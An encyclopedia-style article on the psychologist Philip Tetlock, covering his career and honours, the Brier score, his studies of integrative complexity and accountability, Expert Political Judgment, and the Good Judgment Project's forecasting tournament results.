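# Philip Tetlock: academic career and forecasting research

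## Who is Philip Tetlock, and what posts and honours has he held?

Philip Eyrikson Tetlock (born 1954) is a Canadian-American political psychologist who holds a chair at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), in Philadelphia. He is known for asking people for predictions that events can prove wrong, recording them, and waiting to see what happens. The columnist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces this practice to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and where it would lead. The extent of their disagreement made it unclear what their expertise amounted to.

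Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists he studied did hardly better than chance. *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, was more hopeful and described a small group of people who forecast unusually well. They took part in the Good Judgment Project, a university team that Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, his spouse and closest research partner. The team won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Tetlock is also president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs similar studies on long-range risks and artificial intelligence.

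### Scoring a forecast

"It will rain tomorrow" is easy to mark right or wrong. "There is a 70% chance of rain" is harder, because neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes it. Tetlock's projects deal with this by means of the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists have used for decades. Let *f* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a question with two possible outcomes,

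Brier score = (*f* − *o*)² + ((1 − *f*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*f* − *o*)².

The two terms are always equal, because a forecast that is too low for rain is too high for no rain by the same amount. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2, for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

*Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023), a reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project's data, uses a 70% forecast of rain as an example. If it rains, the forecast's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, as Honner (2023) calculates in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

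Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. Tetlock's own slides for investors, *How much better can we get*, include a 90% forecast that earns 0.02 when it comes off and 1.62 when it fails. This might seem to invite forecasters to hedge, but it does not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, point out that the Brier rule is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The algebra is short. Someone who thinks the true chance is *p* but reports *f* should expect an average score of 2(*f* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. The first vanishes only when *f* equals *p*. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the sums come out like this:

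| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

A forecaster who exaggerates a 70% probability to 90% has an expected score no better than that of someone who knows nothing and answers 50%.

The chimpanzee joke has two versions. Harford's chimpanzee calls everything 50–50, which scores 0.5 on this scale. The one in Tetlock's slides picks its probabilities at random between 0 and 100% and scores about 0.67 on average, which is worse than always answering 50–50. In the same slides, a typical forecaster scores about 0.39 and the best forecasters of the Good Judgment Project score about 0.14.

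Publications also use different scales. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds of Tetlock's institute, uses the one-sided form (*f* − *o*)², which is half the two-outcome figure. The rain forecast above would score 0.09 or 0.49 on this scale. The paper also proposes a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √score), using the one-sided score. Perfect foresight earns 100 and a constant 50% earns 50. The index is easier to read, but the paper's claim that it stays strictly proper is too strong. For a single question it reduces to 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), which a forecaster maximises by moving the forecast to 0 or 100%, as the paper's own footnote on absolute error implies. The index makes sense as an incentive only when applied to an average over many questions.

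Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. The Long Now Foundation, summarising a talk by Tetlock, pairs calibration with "resolution", which is roughly the willingness to make forecasts away from 50% and be right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question, when half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.

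A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists the belief that it does among several common misconceptions. If a cautious forecaster gives 90% to each of a series of events and all of them happen, the score is an excellent 0.02, but the stated confidence was too low every time. The paper also warns against comparing scores across different sets of cases. In forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for clearly defined events and organisers score them afterwards, two people's scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or if someone has corrected for how hard the questions were.

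### Education and posts

Tetlock studied psychology at the University of British Columbia, where he earned a BA with honours in 1975 and an MA in 1976. For his master's, he worked with the psychologist Peter Suedfeld, analysing the content of diplomatic communications. He completed a PhD in psychology at Yale in 1979 with a thesis titled *Attributions As Interpersonal Acts*, supervised by Phoebe Ellsworth. In social psychology, attributions are the explanations people give for their own and others' behaviour. His Wharton School faculty profile, *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, lists two awards from 1975, the Governor-General's Gold Medal for undergraduate work and a gold medal from the British Columbia Psychological Association, as well as fellowships from Yale and the Canada Council during his doctorate.

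Tetlock's current curriculum vitae, *Vita*, omits his MA, as does an earlier *Vita* with citation counts from September 2024. There is little reason to doubt the degree. *Philip Tetlock*, a profile from the Annenberg School for Communication, one of the Penn schools where he has an appointment, dates it to 1976, and Penn's central page on the chair also lists it. The omission may only reflect that academics often drop a master's degree once they have a doctorate.

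The main posts run as follows.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1984 | Assistant professor of psychology | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1984–1987 | Associate professor of psychology | Berkeley |
| 1987–1996 | Professor of psychology | Berkeley |
| 1988–1995 | Director, Institute of Personality and Social Research | Berkeley |
| 1996–2001 | Burtt Professor of Psychology and Political Science | Ohio State University |
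| 2001 or 2002–2010 | Mitchell Professor, Haas School of Business | Berkeley |
| 2011–present | Leonore Annenberg University Professor | University of Pennsylvania |

Tetlock was promoted at Berkeley in 1984 and 1987, according to both the *Vita* and the Wharton profile, and held the further title of Distinguished Professor from 1993 to 1995. Some short biographies wrongly list him as an assistant professor there for the whole of 1979 to 1995. The institute he directed was called the Institute of Personality Assessment and Research when he took it over, and took its present name in 1992. He also worked as a research psychologist at Berkeley's Survey Research Center from 1980 to 1995, and spent 1993–1994 as a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford.

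Tetlock's *Vita* dates the start of his Haas chair to 2001, while the Wharton School gives 2002. The *Vita* is probably more reliable here, because its date leaves no gap after Ohio State and the Wharton profile has at least one outdated entry, which lists him as chairing a group at Haas from 2002 to the "present". An appointment that began partway through the academic year 2001–02 would explain both dates, but no record confirms this. At Haas he also served as associate dean for academic affairs in 2003–2004 and directed the PhD programmes.

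Tetlock is the Leonore Annenberg University Professor of Democracy and Citizenship at the University of Pennsylvania. Penn named him to the chair in December 2010, according to its page *Philip E. Tetlock*, and the appointment began in 2011. Leonore Annenberg endowed the chair in 2006 for a scholar whose work crosses disciplines, under the Penn Integrates Knowledge programme. Tetlock holds it jointly in the School of Arts and Sciences, as professor of psychology, and in Wharton, Penn's business school, as professor of management. He also has a secondary appointment in the Annenberg School for Communication. Tetlock's *Vita* includes political science in the Arts and Sciences post, but Penn's page lists him as professor only of psychology and management.

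Tetlock still holds the chair. The psychology department lists it among current faculty posts in the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip Tetlock*, and the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, called him a Penn and Wharton professor in its October article *AI has a 0.48% chance of killing a tenth of humanity* (2026).

### Honours

Tetlock's first honours were for research in social and political psychology, and came well before most of his forecasting results. The American Psychological Association gave him its early-career award for social psychology in 1986. The International Society of Political Psychology gave him the Erik H. Erikson Award, also for early-career work, in 1987, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its prize for behavioural science research in 1988. The International Society of Political Psychology later gave him two more awards, the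 Sanford Award for professional contributions to the field in 1997 and the Harold Lasswell Award for scientific contribution in 2008.

Two books won Tetlock most of his other honours. *Reasoning and Choice*, written with Paul Sniderman and Richard Brody, won the American Political Science Association's Woodrow Wilson award in 1992. In 2011 the association also gave it the Philip Converse award, which is for outstanding books published at least five years earlier. The Wharton profile lists only the year 1992 beside the Converse award, but that cannot be the date of the prize because the book was then about a year old.

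*Expert Political Judgment* won Tetlock a second Woodrow Wilson award in 2006, this time as sole author, and the association's Robert E. Lane Award for the best book in political psychology the same year. It also won the University of Louisville's Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, then worth $200,000. Tetlock told the Association for Psychological Science that he welcomed the prize as one of several signs that scholars of world politics were taking research on biases in judgment more seriously.

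Tetlock won the 2008 Grawemeyer Award, which was announced in 2007. He dates it to 2007 in his *Vita*, while others date it to 2008. *2008 Grawemeyer winner* (2007), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, reported the award on 6 December 2007. A year earlier, the blog's *2007 Grawemeyer winner* (2006) had named Roland Paris of the University of Ottawa as the 2007 laureate.

In 1999 the National Academy of Sciences gave Tetlock its award for behavioural research relevant to the prevention of nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation supported his work in the same area with fellowships in international security and conflict resolution from 1987 to 1989 and from 1999 to 2001. Penn's page lists him only as a "fellow" of the foundation, without giving the field.

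Two of Tetlock's later awards relate to forecasting tournaments. In 2015 he became an Andrew Carnegie Fellow, with a project on whether the tournaments could open closed minds in debates about domestic and security policy, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Philip E. Tetlock*. In 2017 he and Mellers jointly received the Thomas C. Schelling Award, which the Harvard Kennedy School gives for intellectual work that has had a "transformative impact on public policy". Earlier winners include Daniel Kahneman, Amartya Sen and Esther Duflo.

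Tetlock was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2009, the National Academy of Public Administration and the American Academy of Political and Social Science in 2016, and the American Philosophical Society in 2019. He has also joined the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, which was founded in 2023 and places special emphasis on intellectual courage. It honoured its 60 new members at a ceremony in Washington on 12 November 2025, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Two Penn professors admitted to American Academy of Sciences and Letters*.

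Tetlock's current *Vita* lists no honours from 2026. Its citation figures, from March 2026, give a rough measure of his standing. He had about 72,500 citations on Google Scholar, up from about 67,000 in September 2024, and an h-index of about 120, meaning that about 120 of his publications had each been cited at least 120 times.

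## How did his research lead from political psychology to scoring experts?

Tetlock began by scoring how political leaders reason, and later asked whether anyone's predictions came true. His first measure was integrative complexity, which rates how far a speaker or writer recognises several viewpoints (differentiation) and connects them (integration). According to the University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, coders look at the structure of a person's thought and ignore its content, and they can score almost any verbal material, from letters to taped interviews.

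Scores run from 1 to 7. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives examples from what people wrote about the death penalty. A person who scores 1 calls it barbaric, cites the commandment against killing and cannot see why anyone has trouble with this. A person who scores 3 feels that some crimes call for execution but worries about killing an innocent person. A person who scores 5 explains why victims and criminals see the matter differently, then supports the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. An opponent of the death penalty could also score 5.

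In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) applied the measure to diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 ended in war, while those of 1911, 1948 and 1962 ended peacefully. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity also fell as the 1914 crisis neared its climax, but rose during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, a companion study of United Nations speeches on the Middle East, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) found that complexity generally dropped in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

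Five crises is a very small sample, and the direction of causation is unclear. Simple thinking may make war more likely, but a government that has already decided on war also has little reason to write subtle messages.

### Having to justify a view

At Berkeley, Tetlock studied what makes the same kind of person think in more or less complex ways. He focused on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. Earlier experiments seemed to conflict because accountability made some people less overconfident but led others to conform or hold more firmly to their existing views.

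In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tried to determine when each reaction occurs. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions and asked for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some participants expected complete anonymity. Others expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a set of scales, and the rest marked their positions first. The average complexity of what they wrote was as follows.

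| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People became more self-critical when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what the listener thought, because they could not simply agree and had to anticipate objections. Once they had taken a position, the prospect of defending it made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons why they were right. Commitment alone did not have this effect. When people expected anonymity, their thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote them before or after taking a position. The gain was modest in absolute terms, since a score of 2 is only halfway between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two.

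Participants who knew the listener's politics tended to shift their own positions towards the listener's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the average position was 4.80 with no listener, 5.49 with a liberal one and 4.37 with a conservative one. The researchers had expected this shift to be nearly automatic, but it disappeared among people who gave their positions before writing anything. Conformity in this experiment therefore seems to have required some thought about the listener's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience and snap back once it has gone.

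A chapter from the National Academies reports a similar split across other experiments. Accountability can improve the calibration of probability estimates, but it can also deepen people's commitment to a course of action on which they have already lost too much. A pundit who must defend a published opinion is in the second situation.

Tetlock also studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or convenience. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and spending the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of an administrator who deliberated long over the choice, even one who then saved the child.

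### Predictions that nobody scored

Tetlock's forecasting research began alongside the accountability experiments. In 1984 he joined a National Research Council committee charged with using the social sciences to help prevent nuclear war. He was 30 and by far its most junior member, according to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). He heard renowned specialists on the Soviet Union contradict each other, and counterarguments did not change their minds. Tetlock told the journalist Krueger for Penn's alumni magazine that the committee also had no way to measure how close the world was to nuclear war. Politicians and commentators still made confident claims about the risk.

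Liberals and conservatives had each predicted how the Soviet Union would respond to American policy, and Mikhail Gorbachev defied both sets of predictions. Tetlock (2012) recalled in *How to Win at Forecasting* that almost everyone still had a compelling explanation afterwards. He borrowed another psychologist's phrase and called this an "outcome irrelevant learning situation", because people drew the lesson they already preferred whatever happened.

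Vague language makes such explanations easier, because a commentator who warns that a policy "could" cause a backlash is hard to prove wrong. Tetlock (2015) told his audience in *Edge Master Class 2015* that, without context, people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about a 10% to an 85% chance. The remedy was to ask for a numerical probability that a clearly defined event would happen by a deadline.

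Tetlock ran his first small forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, before Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Later in the decade the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, travelled to Chicago to persuade the MacArthur Foundation to support them. The foundation gave some money, though much less than Tetlock wanted. Kahneman also remarked over lunch in Berkeley that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock adopted this comparison as a benchmark.

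### The study behind *Expert Political Judgment*

In a project that ran from 1984 to 2003, Tetlock gathered forecasts from 284 experts, including academics, government officials and journalists. The experts averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. Tetlock published the results in 2005.

A typical question offered three outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Other questions asked whether a governing party would keep power, whether a country would stay intact or whether its armed forces would grow. Tetlock wanted answers that anyone could later look up, so that neither liberals nor conservatives could dispute the result.

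Experts also answered questions outside their own fields. For example, a specialist on Russia made forecasts about South Africa. Tetlock then compared everyone's forecasts with those produced by mechanical rules, such as "nothing will change" or "the most recent rate of change will continue".

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Some, including Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*, give about 28,000 predictions, while others give more than 82,000. The exact figures reported are 27,451 and 82,361. The larger is eight more than three times the smaller, so it almost certainly counts the probability for each of the three options separately, while the smaller counts each answered question once. A few questions with a different number of options could account for the extra eight. On either count, the average expert answered about 97 questions.

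In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock called overconfidence the major finding. Events that experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. In an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, he said that events they considered 70% likely happened about half the time. On a yes-or-no question, an expert who makes the first error has an expected Brier score no better than that of someone who always answers 50%, and an expert who makes the second has a worse one.

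Experts seldom accepted that they had been wrong. Those who had predicted the break-up of Canada said it was only a matter of time. Others said the Soviet Union would have survived if the 1991 coup plotters had been better organised. Some said their own error was "the right mistake" because the opposite one would have been more dangerous. Tetlock calls such arguments belief system defences. He had found similar reactions in his accountability experiment among people who had already taken a position. But he warned Van Nuys against dismissing all these arguments as excuses, because some predictions do come true later than expected.

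### Foxes and hedgehogs

An expert's politics mattered much less for accuracy than their style of thinking. Tetlock described two styles, the hedgehog's and the fox's, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from an ancient Greek poet. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and work within a single theory or ideology, which they extend to new cases. Foxes "know many little things", draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity. A hedgehog can be a socialist, a free-market libertarian or an environmental pessimist.

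Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both of Tetlock's main measures, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not. The fox is close to the person who scores high on integrative complexity, so Tetlock had in effect returned to his earliest subject, this time testing whether complex thinkers forecast better.

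Tetlock uses the 1996 US welfare reform as an example. Many liberals predicted disaster for single-parent families in inner cities, and many conservatives predicted a revival of the work ethic. He told Van Nuys that little had changed after ten years. A fox would have predicted a mixture of good and bad effects that roughly cancelled out, but that forecast is less interesting on television. Hedgehogs tended to be somewhat more famous. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a 2005 review for the *New Yorker*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

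Tetlock treated accuracy as only half of good judgment. The other half, described in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, is whether people's beliefs are consistent with one another and whether people update them when evidence arrives. A later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the consistency test. Someone who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, independently of other years, should put the chance of at least one war in a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100% and averaging them gives 1%, and both answers are inconsistent with the 1% yearly estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

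### Did the experts really lose to chimpanzees?

Experts do "somewhat better than chance", Tetlock told Van Nuys in the year the book was published, though some are as bad as a chimpanzee throwing darts. He rejected the popular summary of the book, which is that experts forecast no better than the chimpanzee. The experts did not do better than simple extrapolation, and knowing a region well gave them little advantage over experts from other fields.

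Menand's review helped spread the harsher version. The blog Isegoria quotes the review's central passage, which says that on one scale the experts did worse than if they had given all three outcomes an equal chance. That scale was calibration, where the comparison is unfair. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens on every question, so a chimpanzee that gives each a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated, and no expert could beat it. However, the experts showed some discrimination, which the chimpanzee lacks entirely.

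The average also combines two groups of experts, which Tetlock described with Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound in 2011. The first group, mostly hedgehogs, failed to beat random guessing and did worse than it on longer-range questions. The second, mostly foxes, beat random guessing by a modest margin and barely beat the simple extrapolation rules.

Some of Tetlock's own statements are closer to the popular version. In 2012 he said that analysts find it very hard to do appreciably better than chance more than about a year ahead. Kahneman, introducing the same talk, went further and wrote that the book had shown that accurate long-term political forecasting is practically impossible. In the 2023 paper, however, Tetlock and his co-authors write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the book had no data on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile.

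The same paper scored some leftover questions from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is weak evidence about expertise in general, but it casts doubt on the claim that specialist knowledge never helps.

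These distinctions mattered outside universities. The British politician Michael Gove, campaigning to leave the European Union in 2016, cited the book to cast doubt on opposing experts. US intelligence agencies, criticised for their failures before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, saw it as a reason to start measuring accuracy.

### Critics and the 2010 reply

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. Writing for Econlib (2007) about his review essay in *Critical Review*, he argued that the book's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had left out what he called "dumb questions", whose answers seemed obvious. Experts would nearly always get such questions right, while a chimpanzee choosing at random among three options would be right only a third of the time. Caplan had warned in Econlib (2005) that cranks would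 use the chimpanzee comparison to demand equal time for their theories.

Caplan's objection is sound for the comparison with chance. How far experts beat chance depends on which questions a researcher chooses, so no single margin describes experts in general. The overconfidence figures are open to a similar doubt, because psychologists have long found that people are more overconfident on hard questions. The objection is weaker against the other comparisons, because Tetlock scored the extrapolation rules on the same questions as the experts, and the foxes on the same questions as the hedgehogs.

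In a *Critical Review* symposium on the book, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) found the result unsurprising. He argued that experts know an unusual number of facts about their subject, but that nothing in their training teaches them to turn facts into predictions. He recommended formal models instead, and said that some had beaten expert judgment in peer-reviewed tests. Tetlock has a similar view of what experts are good at. He told Knowledge at Wharton that they are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting.

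The symposium, which also included *Putting political experts to the test* by Zeljka Buturovic, ended with Tetlock's reply, "Second thoughts about *Expert Political Judgment*". A year later, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, and Tetlock and Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that either the book or the symposium had already considered each of his defences. In the book's chapter on the hedgehogs' case, Tetlock rescored forecasts to allow for harder questions, near misses and errors that a forecaster had good reason to prefer. The adjustments narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but rarely closed it.

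A different objection comes from the writer Nassim Taleb's school of thought, which holds that unforeseeable shocks shape history. On this view, scoring short-range forecasts may give people false confidence and leave them more exposed to the next shock. Tetlock replied in 2012 that no evidence supported this. He also argued, without offering evidence, that learning humility about the near future would probably make people humbler about the distant future.

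## What did he and Barbara Mellers build at Penn?

*Expert Political Judgment* had measured how well experts forecast without help. At Penn, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers created the Good Judgment Project to find out what makes forecasts better.

Mellers studies judgment and decision-making, including how emotions, past mistakes, attitudes to risk and perceptions of fairness affect people's choices. She told Krueger that she wanted to know why people depart from rational principles and how to describe those departures mathematically. She took a BA at Berkeley in 1974 and a PhD at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1981. By 2010 she held a chair at Berkeley's Haas School of Business and had served as president of the Judgment and Decision Making Society, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Two New PIK Professors*.

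Tetlock and Mellers left Berkeley in the summer of 2010 and taught at Penn as visiting professors from September. In December Penn named them its 11th and 12th Penn Integrates Knowledge professors, effective 1 January 2011. Mellers became the I. George Heyman University Professor, with posts in psychology and Wharton's marketing department. Tetlock said in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *U. appoints two new 'path-breaking' professors* that they usually worked independently and that their planned study of political forecasting was the biggest collaboration of their careers.

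In a 2015 talk, Tetlock said it was hard to tell where Mellers's work on the project ended and his began. His rule of thumb was that "Barb does the deep scientific work and I do the public relations". He was being modest, but their publications reflect this division. Mellers is the first author of the main report on the project's experiments, and Tetlock co-wrote the popular book.

### IARPA's tournament

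The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In September 2011 it opened a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Each team recruited volunteers, combined their forecasts by any method it chose, and reported its probabilities to IARPA at 9 a.m. every day. The tournament ran for four seasons, until 2015, and covered about 500 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

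IARPA wanted questions that were difficult but not impossible to forecast. Its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). This ruled out questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow.

Tetlock and Mellers led their team, the Good Judgment Project, with Don Moore of Berkeley's Haas School (some accounts wrongly place him at Penn). Lyle Ungar, a Penn computer scientist whom Tetlock called the project's top statistician, helped develop the algorithms that combined the forecasts. The team had no fixed idea of what would work, so it ran experiments inside the tournament that could show which of its methods mattered, which a win alone would not have shown.

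### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. The first began with 2,246 volunteers, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were amateurs, but not a cross-section of the public. Most were American, 83% were men and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, and leader boards gave them a reason to care about their scores.

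The researchers randomly assigned people to 12 conditions, one for each combination of three training options and four ways of working. People received no training, learned to build scenarios, or learned to reason about probability. They worked alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts and the price serves as the forecast. Because assignment was random, a difference between groups was probably due to the method rather than the people.

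The training took about 45 minutes. Its central advice was to start with a comparison class, asking how often events of this kind happen before considering what is special about the case at hand. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate this with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. By their count, about 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of countries in the Middle East did. These figures could not show whether Iraq had such weapons, since it had its own history, but an analyst who started from 17% would have needed strong evidence to be nearly certain that it did.

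Over the four seasons, probability training improved the Brier scores of people working alone by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The gain was consistent but small, lowering the average score from 0.38 to 0.35 in the last season. The comparison leaves out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a season, which weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in their forecasts. Those who cited comparison classes were more accurate, but principles from a political science module that the team had added a year earlier showed no such benefit overall. However, forecasters chose which principles to use, and comparison classes may be easier to find for easier questions.

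Using teams was risky, because group members can persuade one another of the same mistake. In the first season, teams had up to 25 members, who exchanged news, reasons and criticism on a website. Teams forecast more accurately than people working alone in both seasons. After the first season, the project took roughly the top 2% of forecasters, five from each condition, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams of 12. These were the average Brier scores for the second season, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

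| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Everyone improved as a question's deadline approached and the answer became clearer. But the superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week.

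*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the scores of the top 2% held up two years in a row. If these forecasters had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the next season, so some of the ability must be real. It is harder to say how much, because the superforecasters also got better teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, acknowledge this problem and ask how well these people would have done without the label. The gap in the table combines the effects of picking good forecasters and treating them differently.

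Good forecasters tended to score well on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reported in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast. Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than most people think possible in politics. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 10% made their scores worse, so the difference between, say, 62% and 58% carried some information.

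### Combining the forecasts

The project's last step was to combine many forecasts into one. A simple average is a good start, but it is often too cautious. Tetlock explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, with the example of a president whose advisers all see a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they have all read the same evidence, the combined estimate should be about 70%. But if one relies on satellite pictures, another on a human source and a third on broken codes, their separate evidence together justifies a figure above 70%.

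The project's algorithm therefore pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, a step called extremizing. It converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of the odds, *G*, and raised it to a power *a*:

combined forecast = *G*ᵃ / (1 + *G*ᵃ).

Three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The product of these odds is 14, and its cube root is 2.41, which corresponds to a probability of 71%. If the exponent *a* is 1.5, the odds rise to 3.74 and the forecast to 79%.

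If the event happens, the more extreme forecast improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.09. If it does not, the score worsens from about 1.00 to 1.25. The adjustment therefore improves the average score only if events that get such forecasts happen more than about 75% of the time, which is the midpoint between the original forecast and the more extreme one. The right value of *a* depends on the crowd, so the project estimated it from data. The project also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records.

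*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that forecasts from superforecaster teams needed little or no extremizing. Tetlock's example would lead us to expect this, since teammates who share what they know are like advisers who have all read the same file.

### How large was the advantage?

Tetlock and colleagues estimated a benefit of about 10% each from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, from training, and from teams or prediction markets. The algorithms added 35% over a simple average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The best algorithm beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

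Other accounts give different margins. Krueger reports that the project beat the University of Michigan's team by 30% and MIT's by 70% over the first two seasons, while the company that grew out of the project gives a range of 35% to 72% over its rivals. The project won easily by any of these figures. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two seasons, so the project no longer faced its original competitors in the last two. It also took in some of their volunteers.

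The project also reported that its best algorithm was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This figure is less informative than the Brier scores because it treats a 55% forecast the same as a 95% forecast, and it includes the days just before a deadline, when many answers are obvious.

### Did they beat analysts with secret information?

The best-known claim about the project is that its forecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. It comes from a column by David Ignatius in the *Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in the project and wrote that the "top forecasters" had beaten the average for such analysts by about 30%. National Public Radio reported the claim in April 2014, and The Washington Times (2014) repeated it the same day, presenting it as a victory for the "average person".

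The published evidence is a study by IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and colleagues, which compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with access to classified information traded on similar questions. On 139 questions from the 2013–14 season, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

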